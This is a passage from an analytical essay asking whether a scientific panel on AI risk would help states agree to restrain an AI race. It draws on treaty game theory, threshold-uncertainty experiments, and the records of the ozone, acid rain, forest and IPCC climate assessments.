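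### What the game leaves out

The two states in the game have the same stakes. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 8 to one of them, perhaps because it is behind and sees racing as its only chance to catch up. It will then race whenever *p* is below 0.5. If a panel convinced both states that *p* was 0.4, the state in front would be willing to restrain if its rival did, but it could work out that the rival would race, so it would race too. Roussel and colleagues describe a related case, "Subversion", in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind also had this kind of effect in practice. The game also allows only one form of restraint, whereas states might have to choose between two rival agreements that favour different sides.

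The example also leaves out private firms, although they build most of the systems in question. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their firms' choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, describes races between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states. Races between companies were especially likely when governments let firms act freely and ignored the risks. A government that accepted a panel's warning would therefore still have to restrain its own industry. The firms may weigh the danger differently, since a company that cares only about profit counts a catastrophe as just the end of its earnings.

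The states also play the game only once. If they played it every year, the threat of retaliation could sustain restraint even at *p* = 0.1. With these payoffs, and leaving aside the chance that a disaster ends the game, a state should show restraint if it values next year's gains at a quarter or more of this year's. Risk can also accumulate over the years. In the AI race experiment, two players who chose the unsafe option did better in any single round than two who chose the safe one. But over the whole race, two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 points each, while two who never did could expect 68 points each multiplied by the chance of surviving. Mutual caution therefore gave the higher expected score once the total risk passed about 13 percent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative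 risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Repetition offers less protection if the race can end. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that ends the game, so the threat of future punishment is weaker when a breakthrough could come at any moment. In their repeated version, cooperation is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when, until it does, the countries earn more if both are cautious than if both race.

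Finally, no player in the game can promise restraint and then race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh's delay represents a mild form of secret racing, because every hidden advance is eventually discovered. A state that thought its rival could hide a large training run permanently would have little reason to become more confident when the rival signed an agreement, and no threat of later punishment would reassure it.

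## When more knowledge helps agreement and when it hinders it

The case for a panel assumes that states become more likely to agree once they share the facts. But in the two-state game, states stopped restraining themselves after learning that the risk was low. Economists and political scientists have found other exceptions, mostly in studies of environmental treaties. In some of these, knowledge does harm even though the treaty would benefit the group as a whole.

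### The veil of uncertainty

The best-known argument that ignorance can help agreement comes from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan's 1985 work on how societies choose constitutional rules. They held that uncertainty makes "potential agreement more rather than less likely" (quoted in Kolstad (2003), *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*). People choosing a rule that will last for decades can't tell what position they will be in when it applies, so they can't tailor it to their own advantage. They prefer a rule whose results they could accept from any position, and because they all face the same uncertainty, they can settle on one that seems fair. The political scientist Oran Young later applied this idea to environmental treaties, where states may not yet know what each of them stands to gain or lose.

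Knowledge can prevent such an agreement by revealing who would lose from it. Suppose that under a treaty two countries would each gain 6 and a third would lose 3. While nobody knows which country will lose, each expects to gain 3 on average, and all three sign. If scientists identify the loser before the treaty is signed, that country refuses, even though the treaty is still worth 9 in total and all three countries agree on the facts.

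A country that learns after signing that it stands to lose may also want to leave, so uncertainty helps only if the commitment holds once countries learn their positions. This is a drawback of the flexible agreements that Koremenos and colleagues favour when the science is unsettled, because an escape clause makes it safer to sign early but also makes it easier for losers to leave.

Other scholars have concluded that uncertainty hinders agreement. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper, who found in his history of treaties against infectious disease that countries were unlikely to cooperate while they disagreed about what their actions would achieve. Kolstad also cites Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett, who compared ten models of the world economy and showed that governments could lose by coordinating policies based on a wrong model. These findings conflict with Young's less than they seem to,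 because Young was concerned with who would gain, whereas Cooper, Frankel and Rockett were mainly concerned with how the world works, which is the kind of question a scientific panel could help answer.

Uncertainty about who will gain can block a good policy, as Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik found for trade reforms. As an invented example, suppose 40 of 100 voters know they will each gain 1 from a reform. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 expects a loss on average, so they vote the reform down, although 60 of the 100 voters would have gained from it. Uncertainty helps agreement more when everyone shares it.

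### Models of treaties with learning

No world government can force a country to stay in a treaty, so economists ask which coalitions are stable, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. They then vary what the countries don't know and when they learn it.

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, consider three countries that don't know how much each will benefit from cutting pollution. If they negotiate before finding out, the countries look identical and all three join. Once they know, their interests differ, and at least one may prefer to stay out. Na and Shin conclude that negotiations should start early and that better scientific information may leave the countries worse off overall.

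*The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) uses a similar model. Each country's payoff is its benefit per unit of pollution cut, multiplied by everyone's total cuts, minus half the square of its own cut. Suppose the benefits per unit are 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which country has which, so each expects a benefit of 2. Members of a coalition choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, so if all three countries join, each cuts 6 units. Each country then expects a payoff of 18, the same as it would expect if it stayed out and the other two made most of the cuts. The model assumes that an indifferent country joins, so all three do.

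If the countries learn their benefits before deciding, the payoffs are as follows.

| Benefit per unit | Payoff if all three join | Payoff if this country alone stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |

The country with the lowest benefit stays out. The other two can't sustain a treaty between themselves either, because the country with a benefit of 2 would get 9.5 as a member and 10 on its own. The total payoff drops from 54 to 29, although the countries knew the sum of their benefits all along. The full coalition was only just stable, so the size of the collapse shouldn't be taken too literally.

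Payments between countries can repair the damage. If the country with a benefit of 3 gives 11 to the country with a benefit of 1, they end up with 25 and 11, and both do better than they would by staying out. Fujita extends Na and Shin's model to any number of countries, allows such payments, and finds that it makes little difference whether countries negotiate before or after they learn.

In Kolstad's model, countries can learn about costs and benefits after joining an agreement but before setting their emissions. He finds that uncertainty by itself makes the coalition smaller, and that learning can make it larger or smaller depending on the parameter values. Kolstad and Alistair Ulph later studied uncertainty about a benefit that is the same for every country. Finus and Pintassilgo report that Kolstad and Ulph found larger coalitions on average, but lower total payoffs, when countries learn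 the benefit before joining.

A bigger coalition can do worse because countries join only while their membership is needed to make the treaty worthwhile. Suppose ten countries can each cut one unit of pollution or none. A cut costs 1 and brings every country a benefit of either 0.12 or 0.48, which are equally likely. If the benefit is 0.12, nine countries have to join before the members gain from cutting. If it is 0.48, three are enough and the other seven free-ride. So if countries learn the benefit before deciding whether to join, six join on average. If they don't, they act on the average benefit of 0.3 and four join. Yet the expected total gain is 6.6 with learning and 8 without it, because countries that know the benefit form the smallest coalition when cuts are worth most.

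In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, countries choose how much to cut emissions. They separate uncertainty about the total benefit of cuts from uncertainty about which countries receive it. The table compares the results when countries learn the benefits before deciding whether to join an agreement with the results when they never learn them.

| What is uncertain | Effect on the coalition without payments | Effect on the coalition with payments |
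|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | None: three members either way | None: three members either way |
| Who benefits | Shrinks from three members to two if there are four or more countries | Grows if there are nine or more countries |
| Both | Shrinks to fewer than three members on average | Grows if there are five or more countries |

When only the total benefit is uncertain, learning raises the total payoff because countries choose better cuts, but it doesn't persuade more of them to join. Free-riding keeps the coalition at three whether there are ten countries or a hundred. In the terms used earlier, missing facts are a slack obstacle to participation, even though they lower the total payoff. This result is fairly discouraging for anyone who expects a better estimate of the total harm to bring reluctant states into a treaty.

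Differences between countries become an advantage when payments are allowed, because those with the most to gain can pay others to take part. In *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2012) also reach much more positive conclusions about learning when they allow payments in a climate model with varied world regions. In the journal version of their paper, Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) describe the conditions under which ignorance helps as "rather the exception than the rule".

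These models have a serious limitation for judging a panel. Finus and Pintassilgo give all their countries the same beliefs, even when the countries are uncertain, and acknowledge that this assumes some agreement about the evidence. Their model can therefore show what happens when everyone learns something new, but not what happens when governments that believed different things come to agree. Finus and Pintassilgo suggest studying whether international bodies that bring views closer together would help cooperation.

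### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

In the cases discussed so far, each extra unit of pollution does a little more harm. Cooperation may be easier if there is a point beyond which everyone suffers a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in a game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, without telling them it was about the climate. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments.

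Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost money. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contribution, but neither was binding. After five practice rounds, they played once for real. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a spinning wheel picked it at the end, with every value in the range equally likely.

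| Threshold in chips | Loss per player | Average chips in the pool | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because one player gave much less than promised. When it was unknown, 16 of the 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of escaping the loss. The other four had at most a 20 percent chance, and none escaped.

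The difference comes from whether one player's contribution can be decisive. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 15 chips each, the last player has to give 15 to reach it. Those chips cost €6 and pay back €0.75, so the player spends a net €5.25 to avoid losing €15. This would be worthwhile even if the loss were only €10, the smallest possible. Uncertainty about the size of the loss therefore gives nobody a reason to contribute less.

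Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game from an assurance game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who buys the chip, and the chip also pays back €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so a self-interested player won't buy it. But all ten players get the same €0.20 benefit, so the chip is worth €2 to the group, and the group does best by contributing all 200.

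Players who didn't know the threshold also proposed higher targets, averaging about 166 chips, but then gave about half as much as the groups that knew it. When the threshold was known and the loss was €15, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent gave less. Players also said that trust mattered more to them when the threshold was known, since they could see that the others had good reason to keep their word. In the two-state game, facts and trust were separate, but in this experiment knowing the threshold seems to have created trust.

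Barrett (2012) had worked out the theory behind this result in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*. When the threshold is known and the benefit of avoiding it is large enough relative to the cost, "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett puts it in the journal version. When the benefit is lower, treaties typically achieve only modest cuts, even if everyone knows exactly where the threshold is.

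How precisely players need to know the threshold was the subject of a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. In their model, full cooperation can sustain itself only if

width of the threshold range ≤ loss ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − what it pays back to its buyer).

With a loss of €15, the range can be at most 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. A range of 145 to 155 is therefore narrow enough, but 140 to 160 is slightly too wide. The players behaved much as the model predicted.

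| Threshold range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 145–155, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Scientists who narrowed the range from 100–200 to 140–160 would have removed four-fifths of the uncertainty without saving any group. The much smaller step from there to 145–155 would have made most of the difference to whether groups escaped. A panel could therefore make steady scientific progress for years with little effect on cooperation.

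In these games the information never improved during play, whereas a panel would keep updating its findings. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a game closer to that situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player started with $40. If a group missed the threshold, its players lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

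Late information can apparently help groups cooperate, but not reliably. Hurlstone and colleagues compared all the groups at a threshold of $120, the average value in every treatment. Ninety percent of groups succeeded when they knew the threshold from the start, and 30 percent when they never learned more. The success rate was 40 percent with the wide warning and 70 percent with the narrow one. With ten groups per treatment, the difference between 30 and 70 percent was not statistically significant, although the narrow warning did significantly raise contributions in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning contributed the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

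In both teams' experiments, players had equal stakes and were told the odds. No player could win a prize by pushing the group over the threshold, whereas a state in an AI race might hope to gain by doing so. The experiments are therefore better evidence about states that share a danger than about states that are also competing.

### When states have reason to shade the facts

The players also got their information from experimenters who had no stake in the outcome, whereas governments often have to rely on each other for it. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, argues that distribution problems and information problems interfere with each other, so an arrangement can solve one but not both.

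For example, suppose two countries are choosing one of two sites for a shared flood barrier, and only the first country has surveyed the ground. Building on the firmer site is worth 4 to each country. The first country also gains 2 in local jobs if the barrier is on its own side. If the survey shows that the far side is firmer, the first country gets 4 by reporting honestly and 2 by lying, so it tells the truth. If the jobs are worth 6 instead, it gets 4 by reporting honestly and 6 by lying, so it will recommend its own side whatever the survey shows. The second country knows this and will ignore the report. The dispute over jobs has made the survey useless, even though both countries want the barrier on firm ground.

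The countries could settle the dispute by agreeing in advance to build on the second country's side, but then they would not use the survey. If they let the survey decide, the first country would have a reason to distort it. An independent surveyor would help, provided the surveyor could inspect the ground without relying on either government.

The same difficulty affects the payments that made agreement possible in the treaty models. In the three-country example, the country with a benefit of 3 had to pay and the country with a benefit of 1 received money. If the payments depend on what countries report, every country has a reason to understate its benefit. Finus and Pintassilgo avoid this problem because everyone in their model learns the true benefits.

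An IPCC-style panel is partly protected from such distortion because it reviews published research. But developers and governments choose which of their own AI test results to publish. If they release only those that favour the rules they want, the panel might review the evidence well but have only a slanted sample to work from.

### Does AI have a known danger threshold?

Better knowledge should help most when it concerns a harm that all states would share, and when states that gain from a treaty can compensate those that lose. If the danger has a threshold, scientists must be able to locate it precisely enough for each state to see that its own restraint matters. States also need a source of evidence that no interested party controls. AI may meet the shared-harm condition for some risks, such as bioterrorism, but it meets the threshold condition much less well.

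Training compute is an obvious candidate for a threshold because it can be measured, but the compute limits in the treaty proposals described earlier can differ by a factor of ten thousand. That gap doesn't measure scientific uncertainty, because the limits mark where rules would begin rather than where disaster would. Still, in the laboratory, a threshold range of about 7 percent either side of the midpoint was already too wide. A compute threshold would also fall over time, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute.

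A threshold based on what a system can do, such as carrying out AI research without human help, would be more closely tied to the danger. Evaluators could test for that ability, but they would still have to show that harm becomes likely at that point and not well before or after it. Some harms from AI may also build up gradually, with no threshold.

Governments could simply agree on a limit, as they did in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, which set a limit of 2 degrees Celsius for global warming. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries' pledges fell well short of what this limit required. An agreed limit can still be useful for checking compliance, but crossing it brings no automatic penalty. For thresholds that science can't pin down, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend creating a penalty by treaty, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out.

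AI may also differ from the laboratory games in how a threshold is crossed. In the games, all the players' chips counted toward one total, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. If a single dangerous AI system could cause a global disaster, restraint by every other state would not make up for the one that built it. States would then be in an assurance game, where each still has to trust the others even if they all know precisely where the threshold is.

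In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, cooperation can hold across a wider threshold range when the loss is larger. In theory, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have sustained cooperation even with a range of 100 to 200. So if a panel convinced governments that an AI disaster would be bad enough, they might hold back even without knowing where the danger begins. But the result also depends on the cost of restraint, so the states that expect the most from advanced AI would be the hardest to deter.

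## What scientific assessments did for agreements on ozone, acid rain, forests and climate

Governments have had scientific assessments to draw on in environmental negotiations since the 1970s. Their record is a rough test of premise 3, that agreement follows, or becomes much more likely, once factual disagreement shrinks. Treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals and on Europe's sulphur pollution led to deep cuts in both. Climate treaties have had much weaker effects, and governments have never signed a global treaty on forests.

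### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set up a framework for cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had dropped by roughly 40 percent. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, existing models could not explain a loss anywhere near that large.

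In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*. They agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Scientists already knew that CFCs were building up in the atmosphere, that chlorine destroys ozone, and that a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer. But nobody had confirmed that ozone was falling worldwide, and some researchers still blamed the Antarctic hole on winds or the solar cycle. Research aircraft were flying into the hole during the final weeks of the talks, and the results linking it to chlorine came out after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators never discussed Antarctica and relied on projections of future losses.

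The governments disagreed about the remedy too. The United States wanted to phase out CFCs almost completely, while the European Community, whose producers exported a lot of them, wanted little more than a cap. They compromised on cutting CFCs by half. Both sides had the same international assessment, which about 150 scientists had produced the year before, so their disagreement was probably more about commerce than science.

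The enforcement problem was unusually mild for ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that controls on CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. In the two-state game, this made restraint the better choice for the United States whatever anyone else did. These estimates depended on science, since a government that doubted the link between CFCs and cancer would have seen only the costs.

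Cheap substitutes for CFCs were still mostly a prospect in 1987, though people often credit the treaty to them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them in about five years if regulation created a market, and it came out in favour of international limits. Yet according to the Centre for Public Impact, its representatives told the US Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis and that the science was not conclusive. DuPont seems to have accepted limits because it feared stricter rules that would bind only American firms, a motive that didn't require it to change its mind about the science.

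Science did more to strengthen the Montreal Protocol than to start it. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern mid-latitudes, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The treaty's design helped, because the parties have to base later decisions on current expert assessments. In 1990 they added a panel on technology and economics to the existing scientific one, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) calls this the "start and strengthen" approach. The protocol is a good example of the flexible agreement that Koremenos and colleagues expect when governments are uncertain about the state of the world.

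China and India stayed out of the protocol at first, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have cancelled much of the reduction elsewhere. Their main objection was that it was unfair for rich countries, which had caused nearly all the damage, to want poorer ones to pay for more expensive chemicals. The protocol already gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, but this did not persuade China and India to join.

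In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of switching away from CFCs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refrigerator factory must spend $5 million on CFC-free equipment that will save it $1 million in running costs. The fund would cover the remaining $4 million. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

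This is about the closest the historical record comes to showing that a distribution problem held back an agreement. Growing evidence of ozone loss since 1987 and the protocol's threat of trade restrictions on non-members may also have led the two countries to join. But they had asked for money and technology, and they joined soon after they were credibly promised both.

### Acid rain

Sulphur dioxide from power stations can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain. From the late 1960s, Swedish and Norwegian scientists argued that foreign sulphur was killing the fish in Scandinavian lakes. Britain and West Germany, two of the largest emitters, were unconvinced. Between 1972 and 1977, eleven countries measured the flows of sulphur together in an OECD programme and found that emissions in one European country measurably affected the air in others.

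The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution followed in 1979, partly because the Soviet Union wanted a safe subject for cooperation between East and West. The convention asked its members to reduce emissions only "as far as possible". Its most useful early product was a joint monitoring programme, EMEP, with measuring stations across the continent and modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow. EMEP calculated how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country.

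In 1985, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount they sent across borders, by 30 percent from 1980 levels. They included West Germany, which had switched from opposing such cuts to supporting them in 1982, after Germans began to fear that acid rain was killing their own forests. Later research found that this fear was exaggerated, so a partly mistaken belief helped bring one of Europe's biggest polluters into the agreement.

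Britain refused to sign, saying the evidence did not justify the cost. Its coal and electricity industries paid for a joint study of the lakes by the scientific academies of Britain, Norway and Sweden. In 1986, while the study was under way, the government accepted enough of the case to announce sulphur-removing equipment for several large power stations. Britain's later sulphur cuts owed a lot to cheap natural gas, but its change of position is still one of the better examples of shared research moving a reluctant government.

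For the next agreement, negotiators used a computer model called RAINS. It came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna that Eastern and Western countries ran together. RAINS combined forecasts of each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them, and EMEP's figures on where the sulphur would land. It compared the result with the "critical load" of each place, which is the amount of acid that its soils and lakes can take without damage. It could then search for the cheapest set of cuts that met a chosen target. In simplified form, the model chose emissions *E* to

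minimise Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ), subject to Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ ≤ *T*ⱼ for every place *j*.

Here *C*ᵢ is country *i*'s cost of holding its emissions to *E*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of those emissions that lands on place *j*. *b*ⱼ is the background pollution at *j*, and *T*ⱼ is the target there.

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake district receives 20 percent of A's sulphur and 5 percent of B's, or 25 units in all, and the target is 15. Each unit costs 2 to remove in A and 1 in B.

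| Plan | Units A removes | Units B removes | Sulphur reaching the lakes | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 40 | 40 | 15 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Cheapest cuts | 50 | 0 | 15 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The cheapest plan saves 20 overall, but A pays 20 more than it would under equal cuts and B pays nothing. The model doesn't settle how to divide the costs, and it could easily make that problem worse because A could see exactly how much it would lose.

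Governments reached an agreement anyway. Under the Oslo Protocol of 1994, they aimed to close 60 percent of the gap between actual sulphur deposition and critical loads, and each accepted its own target. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87 percent from 1980 levels by 2005, Britain by 80 percent by 2010, and Poland by 66 percent by 2010. The RAINS model gave governments a common starting point and let each see what its spending would achieve, but the agreement departed from the model's recommendations. Britain, for example, got several more years than the original plan allowed.

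The agreement was also easier because much of the sulphur a country emits falls on its own territory, so large emitters were protecting themselves as well as others. EMEP's measurements helped too, by reducing uncertainty about the pollution itself and by giving governments a rough check on whether others were cutting emissions as promised.

### Forests

Governments knew a fair amount about deforestation too. *Learning about policy learning* (2018), drawing on data up to about 2010, puts the loss of forest at 13 million hectares a year. Forests were stable or growing in North America and most of Europe, while Africa, South America and parts of Asia were losing theirs to farming and other uses. The paper also reports a general consensus that the existing patchwork of international forest arrangements was failing.

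In 1990, several rich countries called for a forest treaty. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments adopted a statement of principles that they labelled not legally binding. Decades of further talks at the UN have not produced a treaty.

In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov compares forests with ozone, dividing knowledge of each problem into its extent, causes and consequences. He finds that governments had reasonable information on the extent and causes of deforestation, but little reliable evidence that deforestation in one country harms others. The extent of ozone depletion was still uncertain in 1987, but governments accepted that depletion would expose people everywhere to more ultraviolet light. Dimitrov concludes that states need knowledge of cross-border consequences most, because without it they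 can't work out what they would gain from changing another state's behaviour.

If he is right, premise 3 needs to be narrower. A panel could survey a problem very well and settle its causes without giving governments a reason to want a treaty. For AI, the comparable evidence would be about how a system built in one country could harm people in another, rather than how capable the system is.

The forest case has other possible explanations, though. Malaysia and India led the opposition to a treaty and treated forests as a national resource, much as other countries treat oil. They asked why they should give up income that richer countries had already earned by clearing their own land. This dispute over who should give up income would exist even if everyone knew exactly what deforestation does abroad. Governments that objected on other grounds may also have used the missing evidence as a convenient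 argument.

Later events suggest that evidence of cross-border harm isn't enough on its own to produce a treaty. Scientists have since established that deforestation contributes substantially to climate change, which affects every country. Governments responded with REDD+, a voluntary scheme under which countries can receive payments for keeping their forests, but they still have no forest treaty.

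### Climate

Of the four cases, climate is the hardest to reconcile with premise 3. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a report on lessons for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), Hughes credits the IPCC's first assessment in 1990 with providing the shared knowledge base for the UN climate convention of 1992. The IPCC was then still unsure whether human activity was already warming the planet, but by 2021 it called the human influence "unequivocal". If scientific doubt had been the main obstacle, agreements should have become steadily tougher over those three decades.

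The IPCC's assessments have not led to a treaty that sets binding emissions limits for all countries. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries only. A few months before governments adopted it, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries from commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought in nearly every country by letting each choose its own target, with no formal penalty for missing it. According to the IPCC's sixth assessment, greenhouse gas emissions were 54 percent higher in 2019 than in 1990.

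The IPCC has probably helped cooperation on climate to some extent. Its reports have a formal role under the Paris Agreement, where they count as the "best available science" in the review of progress held every five years. Emissions might also have grown faster without the panel, though there is no way to test this. But governments are still arguing about who should pay for solving climate change, even though the size of the problem is much better understood than it was in 1992.

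### How governments argue over the IPCC's findings

This dispute extends to the scientific assessments. At the 2023 climate talks in Dubai, the United Arab Emirates, which held the presidency, claimed that there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, points out that this claim was based partly on the IPCC's own work. The Summary for Policymakers on cutting emissions uses the term "phase-out" only once, about industrial facilities. Governments helped bring this about through their comments on the draft. China asked for softer wording on fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete the term.

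Hai treats the approval of these summaries as a negotiation in which each government seeks a version of the science that will help it in the climate talks. He expects large emitters to prefer weaker findings than countries that emit little, because weaker findings imply smaller cuts. He also expects large emitters to disagree with each other over who is responsible. China and India, for example, might want a summary to stress historical emissions, while the United States would rather stress the recent growth of emissions in Asia.

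His second hypothesis is that scientific uncertainty determines which conflict dominates. When a finding is uncertain, China and the United States can set aside their quarrel over blame and emphasise the doubt together, against vulnerable countries that want a strong reading. When a finding is certain, large emitters can no longer cast doubt on it, so they go back to arguing over which countries it singles out.

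To test this, Hai used published summaries of the plenary sessions that approved six IPCC reports, three from the fifth assessment and three from the sixth. The sample contains 574 scientific statements and 3,655 pairs of countries, drawn from 86 countries. For each statement, he recorded which countries tried to change the wording and which defended it. A pair scores 100 on a statement if the two countries took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides, and 0 if either did not take part. Most scores are 0, so the average is only 0.07.

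Hai also used the recorded interventions to place each country on a single scale of attitudes to the IPCC's drafts. He then compared these positions, and the scores of the pairs, with countries' total greenhouse gas emissions and their voting records in the UN General Assembly. A country's voting record indicates its attitude to the US-led international order, and Hai uses it to represent the dispute over burdens. Both measures are in standard deviations so that they can be compared.

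| What Hai estimated | UN voting position | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Association with a country's place on the IPCC scale | 0.251 | −0.070 |
| Share of the variation in places that it explains | 48% | 13% |
| Effect of a one-unit gap on a pair's agreement | −0.206 | −0.044 (not significant) |
| Change in that effect for each step up in scientific uncertainty | +0.029 | −0.0008 (not significant) |

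The main split is therefore between large emitters with different politics. India and other emerging economies are towards one end of the scale, and the United States and other long-industrialised countries are towards the other. Differences in emissions are a much weaker predictor of who will disagree.

The last row tests the second hypothesis. Hai converts the IPCC's own confidence terms into four levels, from 1 for the most certain statements to 4 for the least. At level 1, a one-unit gap in UN voting lowers a pair's agreement by about 0.24, and at level 4 by about 0.16. Political rivals do clash less over uncertain science, as Hai predicted, but roughly two-thirds of the effect remains. (One sentence in the article calls this interaction negative, but the table and the article's other calculations show that it is positive.)

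The difference is also small in absolute terms. For the countries furthest apart in UN voting, agreement is 0.37 points higher on the least certain statements than on the most certain, and Hai describes that estimate as noisy. The United States and Saudi Arabia took the same side on 14 of the 574 statements and opposite sides on 22. A rise of 0.37 would mean about two fewer disagreements. Hai argues that this is still meaningful, because the United States' predicted rates of agreement with Saudi Arabia and with Japan differ by a similar amount. He calls the evidence for both hypotheses mixed, since the expected clash between large and small emitters over uncertain findings did not appear.

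That clash may be missing because the countries most at risk rarely take part in the debate. Hughes reports that about 120 of the IPCC's 195 members attend its plenaries and only around 40 participate actively. Hai acknowledges that small countries probably look moderate on his scale because their delegations lack the capacity to intervene. UN voting is also a very broad measure, and could reflect general rivalry between governments as well as a specific dispute over who should pay for climate policy.

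The data also begin in 2013, when the basic science was already firm, so they can't show how governments behaved when there was serious doubt about the human role. And the study measures agreement on the wording of a summary, not on policy. Large emitters that agree on a vague finding may still end up with a weak treaty or none. Even so, Hai's results give little reason to hope that governments stop politicising science once it becomes certain. In his account, certainty can shift the argument from how serious the problem is to who caused it.

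### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

An assessment has to influence governments before it can help them agree. The Global Environmental Assessment project, based at Harvard, studied why only some assessments have influence. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues identify three conditions. An assessment must be salient, meaning that it bears on choices its readers face; credible, meaning that they believe its findings; and legitimate, meaning that they think the process was fair and took their concerns into account. Each audience judges these for itself, so an assessment that is credible in Washington may not be legitimate in Delhi.

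The acid rain work did well on credibility, legitimacy and salience. EMEP's figures were credible because scientists from many countries had measured the pollution together, and legitimate because neither bloc controlled the programme. RAINS made them salient by showing each government what a given cut would cost and which lakes and forests it would protect. The forest surveys were probably credible enough, but if Dimitrov is right, they lacked salience for governments that couldn't see how foreign deforestation affected them.

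Clark and colleagues warn that the three conditions can conflict, so institutions have to balance them through their rules on who takes part and what an assessment covers. The IPCC faced such a choice early on. Hughes quotes its first chairman as saying that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". Involving governments made the reports more legitimate, but it also let delegates weaken politically awkward sentences, which can make the reports less credible to scientists and the public.

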